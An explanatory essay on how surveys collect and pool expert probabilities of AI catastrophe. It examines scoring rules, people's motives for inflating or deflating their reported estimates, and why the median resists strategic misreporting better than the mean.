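# How strategically reported probabilities distort pooled estimates of AI catastrophe

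## How individual probabilities of AI catastrophe become one published number

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The phrase spread as shorthand inside the AI industry and reached the newspapers around 2023. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The estimates Scribner lists also vary widely. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives 99.99% and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gives 10–20%, while Yann LeCun, founder of the company AMI Labs, offers no figure but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust."

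Researchers ask dozens or thousands of people for the probability of AI catastrophe, then use a formula, called the pooling rule, to combine the answers into one number that journalists and governments can quote. But people may not report what they believe. A person who believes the probability is 10% might write 30% in the hope that regulators will act, or 1% in the hope that they won't. Either answer is a strategic report, meaning a stated probability that differs from the speaker's belief because the speaker wants to change what others believe or do. How far such answers can move the published number depends a good deal on the pooling rule and on whether anyone ever checks the answers against events.

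Sometimes one person's estimate becomes news without being pooled. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. CBS News put the figure in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Hubinger was backing a colleague, Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Readers of the CBS story know whose number it is and where he works, so they can discount it if they choose, which they can't do with a pooled figure.

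### From questionnaire to headline

The most widely cited pooled figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 its *FAQ* still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon", so the figures in circulation come from the 2023 survey.

In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that 2,778 people took part, about 15% of those contacted.

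A hypothetical respondent, a computer vision researcher, estimates when machines will manage a few particular tasks, such as folding laundry. She also splits 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". At the end, the software randomly assigns her one of three versions of a more direct question. About half the respondents get the main version, which is how probable it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Roughly a quarter get a version in which the cause is human inability to control advanced AI, and the rest get the main wording with a limit of 100 years. She gets the main version and types 5. AI Impacts pays respondents about $50 each for taking part, regardless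 of their answers.

Her 5 joins 1,320 other answers. The median of the lot is 5% and the mean is 16.2%. The version about loss of control has a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, from 661 people, and the 100-year version has 5% and 14.4%, from 655. For the "extremely bad" slot in the five-outcome question, which nearly everyone answered, the median is again 5% but the mean is only 9%. (Why wording moves the answers is a separate problem from strategic reporting, though it can produce similar gaps.)

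So anyone summarising the survey in one line can choose from several correct numbers. Grace and colleagues' abstract omits these medians and means and reports instead that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, put at least a 10% chance on outcomes as bad as extinction. The press mostly reported the median. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the January 2024 headlines as variations on one theme, that researchers think there is a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity. That phrasing drops disempowerment from the outcome. It also makes 5% sound like a consensus, when it was the median of answers with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

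### Five ways to pool the same ten answers

To compare the rules, suppose ten people give these probabilities: 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%.

- The mean adds the answers and divides by ten. It comes to 16.4%.
- The median is the middle answer after sorting, or the midpoint of the two middle answers when the count is even. Here it is 5%.
- A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of answers from each end and averages the rest. Without the lowest and highest answers, the remaining eight average 10.4%.
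- The geometric mean of odds converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability. It gives 5.1%.
- The share giving at least 10% is a head count. Four people out of ten qualify, so it is 40%.

The invented answers are distributed roughly like the real ones, which is why their mean and median are so close to AI Impacts' figures. Estimated probabilities of rare disasters cluster near zero, with a few much higher, and the high ones raise the mean. In the example, the person who answered 80% accounts for almost half of the sum of the answers. In the real survey, the lower half of the 1,321 respondents answered 5% or less, so they contribute at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2%. The upper half must contribute at least 13.7 points, so they averaged at least 27%. "Researchers say 5%" and "researchers say 16%" are both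 defensible, and they differ because some respondents answered well above the median.

The geometric mean of odds is close to the median here, but it measures distance in ratios. Lowering an answer from 1% to 0.1% moves the result down about as far as raising it from 1% to 9% moves it up, since each change multiplies or divides the odds by roughly ten. If the most optimistic of the ten people says one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the geometric mean of odds falls from 5.1% to 2.6%, while the mean falls by a hundredth of a percentage point and the median doesn't change. The method can't handle an answer of exactly zero, because zero has no logarithm, so whoever pools the answers has to delete the zeros or replace them with some small number. Some people do answer zero, and the choice of replacement can then affect the result more than most of the real answers do.

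Each rule suits a different purpose. The mean suits a planner who thinks any of the respondents might be right, because it equals the probability you would hold if you were going to adopt the view of one of the ten people at random and didn't yet know whose. The median suits a reader who wants to know where the typical respondent stands. The trimmed mean is a compromise for people who distrust the extremes but still want the size of the other answers to count. Some people average log-odds because evidence tends to multiply odds. None of these rules is neutral, and a published figure is hard to interpret without knowing which one produced it.

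The share of respondents giving at least 10% differs from the other summaries because it is a percentage of people, not a pooled probability. An answer of 10% counts the same as an answer of 95%. The cutoff is also a number that respondents often give, so the wording matters. In the example, 40% of respondents gave "at least 10%" but only 30% gave "more than 10%", because one person answered exactly 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed version of the AI Impacts survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports shares of 47%, 51% and 41% for the three direct questions, and uses "at least" in the abstract and "greater than" in the body. With so many round answers, the shares under the two wordings could easily differ by several percentage points.

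Survey results are still often reported as the share of respondents above a threshold. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that three-quarters of the respondents to one forecasting survey gave over a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. The newest headline share measures a policy preference rather than a probability. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development, a view someone could hold whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 2% or 60%.

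### The main surveys and what they asked

Besides AI Impacts, three exercises supply most of the figures that matter here.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. Grace and colleagues report 95% intervals of 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts. The top of the experts' interval is about twenty times the bottom, so even if every expert answered honestly, 3% is a rough estimate of the median that a larger group of similar experts would have given.

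In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who work on risks to humanity's survival, polled attendees on the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers publicly. Those answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. People who have made a career of these risks are likely to give high estimates, so the results describe that community rather than AI researchers in general.

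The most recent survey is Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The panel gave separate forecasts for slow progress, where AI stays a capable assistant, and rapid progress, where by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

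| Survey | Who answered | When | Outcome | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, main version | Authors at six AI venues | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| XPT | Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 88 | – | 0.38% |
| XPT | AI experts | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | part of a group of 59 that includes nuclear and biorisk experts | – | 3% |
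| AI safety leaders | Summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, no cause named | 59 | 34% | 25% |
| LEAP Wave 9 | AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | – | – | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The outcome column deserves more attention than the medians because the medians refer to different events. If AI killed a fifth of humanity and the rest recovered, only LEAP's definition would be met. If everyone lived comfortably but permanently had no say in anything, that might count under the AI Impacts and summit poll definitions, but not under those of LEAP or the XPT. Some summit respondents supplied their own definitions of disempowerment, and one remarked that it is hard to define. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The summit question also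 doesn't mention AI, so its total should include the risks respondents see from nuclear war or engineered disease. The table therefore can't show a trend or how far two groups disagree about the same outcome.

LEAP's figures of 2% and 10% are also conditional on different scenarios, so a reader who wants one overall figure needs to know how likely each scenario is. The organisers had published what looked like those probabilities, but a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, pointed out that they had actually asked what share of panelists would later say that the world most resembled each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute then changed the report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will pick the rapid scenario for 2030. This is not a 23% chance of rapid progress, because an expert who is sure that progress will be moderate could give the same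 answer if they expected 23% of panelists to misjudge it as rapid. The original wording misrepresented what the respondents meant, although nobody was trying to mislead.

Some critics would discard the whole table. Amanda Shendruk, a data journalist, argues that p(doom) is a hunch expressed as a percentage and that pooling turns many baseless numbers into "a single baseless number" (Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*). Hinton largely agrees about the individual estimates, and told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess." Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting and that the answers shift with the framing of the question. They add, correctly, that averages of many noisy guesses have been fairly accurate in other settings. But in those settings somebody could eventually look up the answer,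 and it is hard to know whether the success carries over.

AI Impacts has a better reply, which is that the survey disproves the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Used this way, the pooled number measures opinion, and most of Shendruk's objection no longer applies, because a hunch is still an opinion. But this defence works only if respondents reported their actual hunches. Misreporting is therefore at least as much of a problem when the surveys are used to measure opinion as when they are used to estimate the risk itself.

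### Scoring, and why it gives out here

Forecasting tournaments have a standard way to keep people honest, which is to wait for the event and score the forecast. The commonest formula is the Brier score: the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports r. She expects to lose (1 − r)² with probability p and r² with probability 1 − p, and the sum rearranges to

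expected loss = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term depends only on what she believes, so her report doesn't affect it. The second is the expected penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when r equals p. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to do best by stating her real belief.

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of catastrophe is 10%. Her expected loss is 0.09 if she reports 10% and 0.13 if she reports 30%. Exaggerating therefore raises her expected loss by 0.04, or $40 if the organisers charge $1,000 per point. The increase grows with the square of the gap between her report and her belief, so it would be four times as large if she reported 50%.

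The penalty applies only if the question resolves and someone then pays. Let s be the probability that both happen, and suppose for now that s does not depend on the outcome. The expected penalty for reporting 30% is then s × 0.04, so an expected penalty of $40 shrinks to 40 cents if s is 1% and to nothing if s is 0. Delay also shrinks the penalty. The XPT panel answered in 2022, 78 years before 2100. Most of the panel will be dead by then, and at a discount rate of 5% a year, a $40 penalty due in 2100 was worth about 89 cents in 2022.

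If AI kills everyone, nobody is left to collect a payment, so the "yes" half of the formula drops out and the expected loss is (1 − p)r². A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% expects to lose 0.009 by reporting 10%, 0.081 by reporting 30%, and nothing by reporting zero. Zero is the best report for anyone who isn't certain of extinction. A scoring rule that is proper for events such as rain therefore gives forecasters a reason to understate the probability of extinction. Reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting another panel's forecasts, is one attempt to get around this.

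LEAP's question is easier to score in principle, since a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity could leave many people alive to check the forecasts. But each forecast is conditional on one of two scenarios, and at most one of them will happen, so at least one set of forecasts can never be tested.

The AI Impacts question, the one behind the 5% headlines, is the least suited to scoring of all. It has no deadline, so it can never resolve to "no"; another century without extinction would leave it open. It could resolve to "yes", but only if humans had gone extinct or permanently lost power over their affairs, and any survivors would be unlikely to score the survey. For that question s is zero, and so is the expected scoring penalty for any answer from 0% to 100%.

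## What counts as a strategic report, and why people might inflate or deflate

A respondent can shade her answer to an unscorable question without penalty, but she still needs a motive. Many people have proposed motives, mostly attributing them to people they disagree with. A strict definition of "strategic report" helps in weighing these proposals, because several ordinary habits produce numbers that look strategic but aren't.

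A report is strategic if the speaker states a probability other than the one she believes, and does so because of how she expects it to affect other people. Inflation is stating a number above her belief, and deflation is stating one below it. For example, a researcher who believes 30% deflates if she tells a minister 10% so that he doesn't end the meeting. If she tells him 30%, she isn't misreporting, even if she hopes to frighten him.

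Choosing what to talk about isn't misreporting either. Hinton told the University of Edinburgh in an interview that after leaving Google he concentrated on the existential threat because people already recognised the other threats, while many dismissed this one as science fiction. He chose his emphasis for its effect, as anyone giving a warning does, but that isn't evidence that he misreports his probabilities.

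Whether a report counts as strategic depends on the effect the speaker expects it to have, and she may be wrong about that effect. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, a post on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), argues that people who understate their views rely on predictions about public debate that they have little hope of getting right. If so, some strategic reports backfire, but they are still included in the pooled estimate.

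In most cases, a reported probability is strategic if the respondent would have given a different number had she believed that nobody would change an opinion or a decision because of her answer. The opinion she hopes to change needn't be about AI. A junior employee who says 2% so that her manager will think her sensible is reporting strategically, because she would give a different number if she knew her manager would ignore her answer.

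### Hard cases

Expressive reports come closest to strategic ones. Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, examine the idea that people insincerely give political survey answers that suit their side because doing so benefits them psychologically. Similarly, someone who believes the probability of AI catastrophe is 15% might write 60% because serious people in her circle give numbers like that. She would do so even if she knew her answer would influence nobody. Her answer adds the same 45-point error to the pool whether she is expressing herself or lobbying. But her motive matters for preventing the error, because a pooling rule that makes exaggeration useless removes a lobbyist's reason to exaggerate but not an expressive respondent's.

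Holding a sincere but motivated belief is different from reporting strategically. Suppose an engineer at an AI company believes the probability of catastrophe is 1% and reports 1%, but would believe 5% if he worked somewhere else. His answer is honest, so a survey measures his opinion correctly. But if someone reads the pooled answers as an estimate of the risk, his answer distorts that estimate as much as if he had believed 5% and reported 1%.

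In practice it is hard to tell the engineer from a liar. In some surveys, Democrats and Republicans give different answers about plain facts, such as whether the economy is growing. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a 2019 review by Bullock and Lenz, concludes that these gaps often don't reflect sincere, considered differences of belief, but that their cause is hard to identify. One possible cause besides insincerity is that people work out an answer on the spot and their loyalties influence which facts come to mind. An engineer who thinks of the reassuring arguments first could arrive at 1% this way without ever having believed 5%.

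Rounding is mostly harmless. If one person in a sample of a thousand believes 9% and reports 10%, she raises the mean by a thousandth of a percentage point. But she also joins the group reporting "at least 10%", so rounding can change the size of that group even when nobody is trying to influence the result.

Deference is harder to classify, as an example from Hinton shows. In a June 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, he said he actually thinks the risk is above 50% but doesn't say so, because other people think it's lower. He then offered 10–20% as a figure that takes account of the opinions of everybody he knows. The reason he gives is that people he knows disagree with him, which is evidence about the risk, so "I don't say that" may not be the admission of deflation it sounds like. He doesn't suggest that a higher figure would be badly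 received, and someone trying to hide one would be unlikely to disclose it in a recorded session.

The philosopher Zach Barnett's term for the higher figure is "inclination". In *Six Roles for Inclination*, a person is inclined towards her original judgement if it still seems right to her even though she accepts that the experts are probably right. Hinton's inclination is above 50% and his considered belief is 10–20%. He can honestly report either, provided he makes clear which it is, but people who quote him often don't make this clear. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives only the figure above 50%, and Axios gives only 10–20%. A reader who saw both could easily suspect Hinton of telling different audiences different things.

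Deference can distort a pool even when everyone is honest. Suppose five people reason independently and arrive at 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 50%, a mean of 14.4%. The person at 50% sees that she is alone and reports the group's mean instead, while the others report their own figures. The mean falls to 7.3% because the four lower answers now count twice, once directly and once through her. If all five had reported the group's mean, it would have stayed at 14.4%, so the distortion comes from mixing independent answers with deferential ones.

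Barnett argues that inclinations can make a group's inquiry more accurate. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, gave compatible advice in her talk *Will AI end everything?* She suggested coming up with your own guess before mixing it with other people's, or at least separately. Her survey's main question doesn't specify whether respondents should give their own guess or one that takes other people's into account, so the pooled answers probably include both.

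Other people have no stable number to misreport. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was asked about the chance that badly built AI would cause human extinction. He answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. In 2023, Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, accepted an interviewer's range of 10% to 90% as his own. (*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes both.) In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said that "we don't know how to estimate the probabilities."

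In an essay against basing policy on AI risk forecasts, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) note that the theory of honest forecasting assumes a single true belief, but people's beliefs tend to span a wide range. Say a respondent finds three stories about AI equally plausible, and they imply probabilities of 1%, 5% and 60%. The average is 22% and the middle value is 5%. A scoring rule would reward her for reporting the average, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle value may be closer to what people ordinarily mean by a true belief. She could report either in good faith, so a change from 5% to 22% wouldn't show that she had started to exaggerate.

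People who hold a range of probabilities can also misreport by choosing which part of the range to state. Someone whose honest view is "somewhere from 5% to 50%" can say 50% to a senator and 5% to an investor, and both numbers lie inside her range. But if she would have said 20% to an indifferent audience, with nothing at stake, both answers are strategic, and either one would distort a pooled estimate. This is probably the most tempting form of misreporting, since it never requires anyone to say something they think is false.

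### Reasons to go high

The simplest argument for inflating comes from thebigmuscle, a user of the discussion site LessWrong. Your friend puts p(doom) at 1% and you put it at 10%. You say 20%, hoping that a larger gap will make your friend revise further and end up closer to 10%. The lie is meant to leave the friend with a more accurate belief, at least by your lights, which makes it easier to excuse than most lies. (How far to overshoot depends on how the friend, or the survey, combines the numbers.)

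Someone replied to the post asking whether the situation was symmetric, since the friend could say 0.1% to pull your estimate down. The poster answered that personal and professional incentives vary but "the moral incentive will always be towards exaggerating your belief", and admitted having trouble explaining why. A plausible reason is that someone who believes 10% thinks everyone's life may depend on persuading people, whereas someone who believes 1% sees less to lose if the conversation goes badly. But that holds only if the friend sees little harm in caution. A friend who expects AI to cure cancer may think that every year of delay kills millions, which would give her a moral incentive to say 0.1%.

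None of this is testimony that anybody has inflated a number. The poster describes a temptation, using an invented conversation.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose a different motive. They consider the AI safety community insular, and say its members now seem to state high numbers partly to show that they belong and take the cause seriously. If they're right, most of these answers are expressive, and some may not be misreports, since a person can signal membership by stating a sincere belief. This is their impression of a community they criticise, and they present no cases of people whose stated numbers exceeded their beliefs.

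Even *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which is meant to alarm its readers, complains that Silicon Valley insiders swap their estimates "like baseball cards", often without much connection to reality. The complaint carries more weight than it would from a sceptic, because discrediting the high estimates it had just listed would not obviously help the paper's case. But it supports only the idea that people use the numbers socially, which might lead them to report low estimates as easily as high ones.

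Career interests can also push estimates upward. In an EA Forum discussion of a survey of AI risk researchers, one commenter who had done AI-related work and expected to do more acknowledged that higher estimates make that work seem more important, and described this as a possible bias in their own thinking. This is a reason to suspect motivated belief, which promising anonymity would not correct.

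### Reasons to go low

The best first-person account of someone shifting the probability they report comes from the same discussion. A forecaster wrote that after two conversations with people he thought high probabilities would put off, he noticed that he had unintentionally given lower figures than he normally would. The figures were for transformative AI arriving within about ten years, not for catastrophe, though the pressure would presumably be similar.

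By the definition above, this is a borderline case. The number he gave differed from his usual belief, apparently because of his audience, but he had no plan to persuade anyone. He also acknowledged that estimates vary naturally each time someone asks, so two conversations are weak evidence of an audience effect. If the effect is real, though, a respondent could deflate an estimate without knowing it and would sincerely deny having done so.

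The forecaster also described resisting the same pressure when he filled in a survey of researchers in August 2020. He felt uneasy about giving 65% to things he expected a number of reputable colleagues to put at only 10%, because he worried about making himself or the community look weird. He gave his real numbers anyway, in a survey he believed was anonymous.

Evidence of pressure at work is easier to find than evidence that people give in to it. The replies to thebigmuscle include a report of being judged for having a high p(doom) and a complaint that incentives at the writer's workplace "push towards lower p(doom) than I have." The discussion doesn't show whether anyone lowered their number as a result.

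Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023) wrote in an EA Forum post that many people in AI safety believe there is more than a 10% chance of everyone dying unless progress towards human-level AI stops, but haven't said so publicly. They say these people hold back so that politicians will find them reasonable and AI companies will keep talking to them. This testimony is second-hand, and Leahy and Alfour name few of the people they mean. They were also campaigning for a halt, so they had an interest in showing that many others secretly agreed.

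They also call this concealment lying. A commenter objected that hiding a belief may mislead, but people don't normally call it a lie, and it isn't dishonest to advocate a second-best policy. Somebody who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15. The distinction matters for a pooled estimate because a researcher who believes 30% and campaigns for modest safety rules hasn't reported a probability. If she then answers 5% on a survey, she has made a strategic report, and if she declines to answer, she has changed who is in the sample.

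Nate Soares tells a similar story in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). The institute (MIRI) has long warned that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. At a dinner with an elected official, Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but their boldest statements were about risks such as AI perhaps helping Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence could start to threaten humanity's survival in as little as three years.

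If Soares judged the guests correctly, the anecdote shows that people can soften a message needlessly, but it doesn't show anyone stating a false probability. Other people have suggested to Soares that officials at such dinners just repeat what they think their supporters want to hear. The essay also promotes a book Soares co-wrote, whose selling point is its bluntness.

Soares is more convincing on how hard it is to learn whether inflating or deflating works better. A friend of his was helping to draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety reports from AI companies, and Soares advised the friend to be much more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, the friend concluded that it should have been even milder, while Soares concluded that it was so mild that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary industry regulation. Two people with the same goal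 and the same evidence could therefore shade their reported probabilities in opposite directions.

### Money pulls both ways

Hubinger's public estimate of over 10% came weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Axios reports that many people saw the post as either a communications gaffe or calculated fear marketing. According to the marketing theory, a product capable of killing everyone must be very powerful, and therefore worth buying. According to the gaffe theory, the estimate scares off investors, and the company wishes Hubinger had kept quiet. Both theories are based on the same estimate and the same listing.

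The theory that the 10% is marketing fits the rest of the post poorly. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which is hard to read as a sales pitch. The 10% could still be insincere, but a proposed motive should explain the whole post, and marketing explains only the 10%.

A large company might also want people to be alarmed because regulation would burden its smaller rivals more. J.D. Vance made roughly this argument in a remark that MIRI quotes, warning that regulation would entrench the existing technology companies. As for reasons to deflate, Leahy and Alfour report that many leaders of AI companies will say in private that progress should stop, but won't say so in public because it would hurt their ability to race one another. This report is also second-hand, and it concerns a policy rather than a probability. Nobody has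 shown that either incentive changed a figure anyone gave in a survey.

### Why a motive proves so little

It is easy to think of a motive for any reported probability, so being able to think of one is no reason to adjust the estimate. If a safety researcher says 40%, we can attribute it to loyalty, and if she says 4%, to wanting to seem respectable. If a company employee says 40%, we can attribute it to advertising, and if he says 4%, to protecting the share price.

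People also tend to look for motives on one side only. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey, told Scientific American that vague notions of extinction serve as a "smokescreen" for more mundane and urgent problems. Leahy and Alfour see the moderate statements as the smokescreen. Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why estimates might be too high but put the reasons they might be too low in a footnote, as out of scope. They argue that advocates of restrictive policies rely on high estimates and so carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable rule for a debate about regulation, but judging whether a pooled figure is too high or too low requires giving both sets of reasons equal consideration.

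A proposed motive would answer the objection if it led to a prediction, made in advance, that could turn out wrong. If people fear seeming strange, they should give lower numbers in front of sceptics, and if they use high numbers to show commitment, they should give higher ones in front of worried colleagues. A researcher could ask the same people the same question in front of each audience, close enough together that no news about AI comes out in between. Having them write down a number privately beforehand would help more, because their public answers could then be compared with it. Comparing anonymous answers with named ones is a weaker version of this test.

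Even good experiments may not show whether people believe the probabilities they report. Political scientists can ask about facts they can check and penalize false answers, but Malka and Adelman still find the evidence for insincere answers on divisive political matters "limited and ambiguous." They add that when a penalty makes people abandon a partisan claim, the claim was often one of several interchangeable ways to justify an allegiance that doesn't change. Something similar could happen with p(doom). Someone who says 60% in conversation and 20% when money is at stake may support the same policies in both cases, and it would be hard to tell which number, if either, she had believed all along.

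## How the pooling rule rewards or punishes exaggeration

A respondent can move a published probability only through the pooling rule, so a lie that helps them under one rule may be useless under another. Suppose five respondents believe the probability of AI catastrophe is 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%, respectively, and each cares only about getting the published figure as close as possible to their own belief.

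If all five answer honestly, the mean is 11.6% and the median is 5%. If the person who believes the probability is 40% reports 100% while the others stay honest, the mean rises to 23.6% and the median stays at 5%. She wants the mean to be 40%, but she can't report more than 100%.

### How averaging becomes a tug-of-war

The other four now have a reason to lie too. The person who believes 10% can lower the mean from 23.6% to 21.6% by answering 0%. The other three gain in the same way, and once all four answer 0%, the mean is 20%. It stays there because the four can't answer below 0% and the fifth is already at 100%.

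No mean other than 20% would be stable. Renault and Trannoy (2003) prove this for averages in general in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*. At a stable mean, anyone whose belief is below the mean must be answering 0%, and anyone whose belief is above it must be answering 100%, because otherwise they could move the mean closer to their belief. The mean can't be 10% or less, since the person who believes 40% would answer 100%, which makes the mean at least 20%. It can't be 40% or more, since the other four, who believe 10% or less, would all answer 0%, and the mean couldn't exceed 20%. If the mean is between 10% and 40%, one person answers 100% and four answer 0%, so the mean is 20%.

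Four of the five end up worse off than if everyone had been honest, since 20% is farther from their beliefs than 11.6% is. But none of them can do better by going back to honesty, because that would raise the mean further. They lose out because together they can take only 18 points off the total, which lowers the mean by 3.6 points, while the fifth person can add 60, which raises it by 12.

The 20% also carries little information about how worried anyone is, because it would be the same whether the fifth person believed 25% or 99%. If she believed 15%, she would report 75%, and the mean would be 15%.

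Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, give a formula for the strategic mean of n people whose answers count equally. It is the median of their n beliefs and the n − 1 fixed numbers 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n. For the panel of five, the fixed numbers are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, so the strategic mean is the median of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 40%, 60% and 80%, which is 20%.

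In a large group the rule is even simpler. One answer hardly moves the mean, so almost nobody can place it exactly on their own belief. Call the strategic mean m. Everyone who believes more than m answers 100% and everyone who believes less answers 0%. The mean of a set of zeros and hundreds is just the share of hundreds, so

m = the share of people who believe more than m.

This has only one solution, because the share of people whose beliefs are above m can only fall as m rises. If a thousand people are divided equally among the panel's five beliefs, 20% of them put the probability above 20%, so the strategic mean is again 20%.

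Renault and Trannoy also work out how far m can be from the honest mean, μ. It must lie between 1 − √(1 − μ) and √μ. If the honest mean of a large group is 11.6%, the strategic mean could be anything from 6% to 34%, depending on how the beliefs are spread. It is above the honest mean whenever beliefs become steadily rarer as they get higher, which is roughly the pattern in surveys about AI catastrophe. (The paper puts the largest possible gap at 21 points, but its own bounds allow nearly 25. If half the group believes 0% and half believes slightly over 50%, the honest mean is about 25% and the strategic mean is 50%.)

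As a real-world example, Renault and Trannoy point to a French tax that firms pay towards training. Each firm chooses which institutions receive its money, so the overall split is a weighted average of the firms' choices. Firms typically give everything to one institution, which fits the theory, though small firms may do so just to reduce paperwork.

The AI surveys don't show the extreme exaggeration that averaging can reward. If everyone in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had exaggerated as much as possible to pull the mean toward their own estimate, nearly all the answers would have been 0% or 100%. With a mean of 16.2%, the median would then have been zero and the standard deviation about 37 points. The actual median was 5%, and the standard deviation was 23 points. One reason may be that each respondent has so little influence on the mean. Among 1,321 people, someone who says 100% instead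 of 40% raises it by less than 0.05 percentage points.

### Why the median removes the incentive

In the honest panel, where the median is 5%, the person who believes 10% can't bring the median closer to his own estimate by lying. Raising his answer to 30% or 100% doesn't change the median, because two answers are still above 5% and two below. If he drops his answer to 0%, the sorted list becomes 0, 1, 2, 5, 40 and the median falls to 2%, which is farther from what he believes.

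Likewise, the people at 1% and 2% can't move the median toward their beliefs. Lowering their answers has no effect, and raising them past 5% pushes the median further away. The person at 5% already has the result she wants.

This argument doesn't depend on the others being honest. Whatever numbers they report, each person's belief will still be above, below or equal to the resulting median, so the same reasoning applies and nobody has to guess what the rest will do. The median is therefore strategyproof, meaning that no respondent can ever bring the result closer to their own belief by misreporting it.

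Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, shows that only a type of median can be strategyproof, treat all respondents alike, and never pick a figure when another would suit someone better and nobody worse. Such a rule takes the median of the real answers together with some fixed ballots, which are numbers the organiser adds before seeing any answers. There must be fewer fixed ballots than respondents.

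For a panel of five, the organiser can add four fixed ballots and take the median of all nine. Two ballots at 0% and two at 100% cancel out and leave the panel's ordinary median, 5%. Four at 0% give the panel's lowest answer, 1%, and four at 100% give its highest, 40%. Ballots at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% give 20%, the same as the mean after everyone had lied. All of these rules are strategyproof, so an organiser with five honest answers could publish 1%, 5%, 20% or 40%. Strategyproofness is a reason to trust the answers, but it doesn't show which summary of them best estimates the risk.

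### Trimming, log-odds and limits on answers

Two of the rules between the mean and the median reduce the influence of high answers, so they appear to discourage exaggeration.

| Pooling rule | Everyone honest | Only the 40% believer exaggerates | Everyone strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.6% | 23.6% | 20% |
| Trimmed mean, without highest and lowest | 5.7% | 5.7% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.7% | 39.6% if she says 99.999% | never settles |
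| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The trimmed mean stops a lone exaggerator. But *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) shows that people still have reason to give extreme answers unless the trimming leaves only the median. In the panel, the three members with the lowest estimates answer 0%, the member who believes 10% answers 30%, and the member who believes 40% answers 100%. The organiser drops the 100% and one of the zeros, then averages 0%, 0% and 30% to get 10%. The member who believes 10% got the result he wanted by tripling his number. Without the 100% above it, his 30% would have been dropped.

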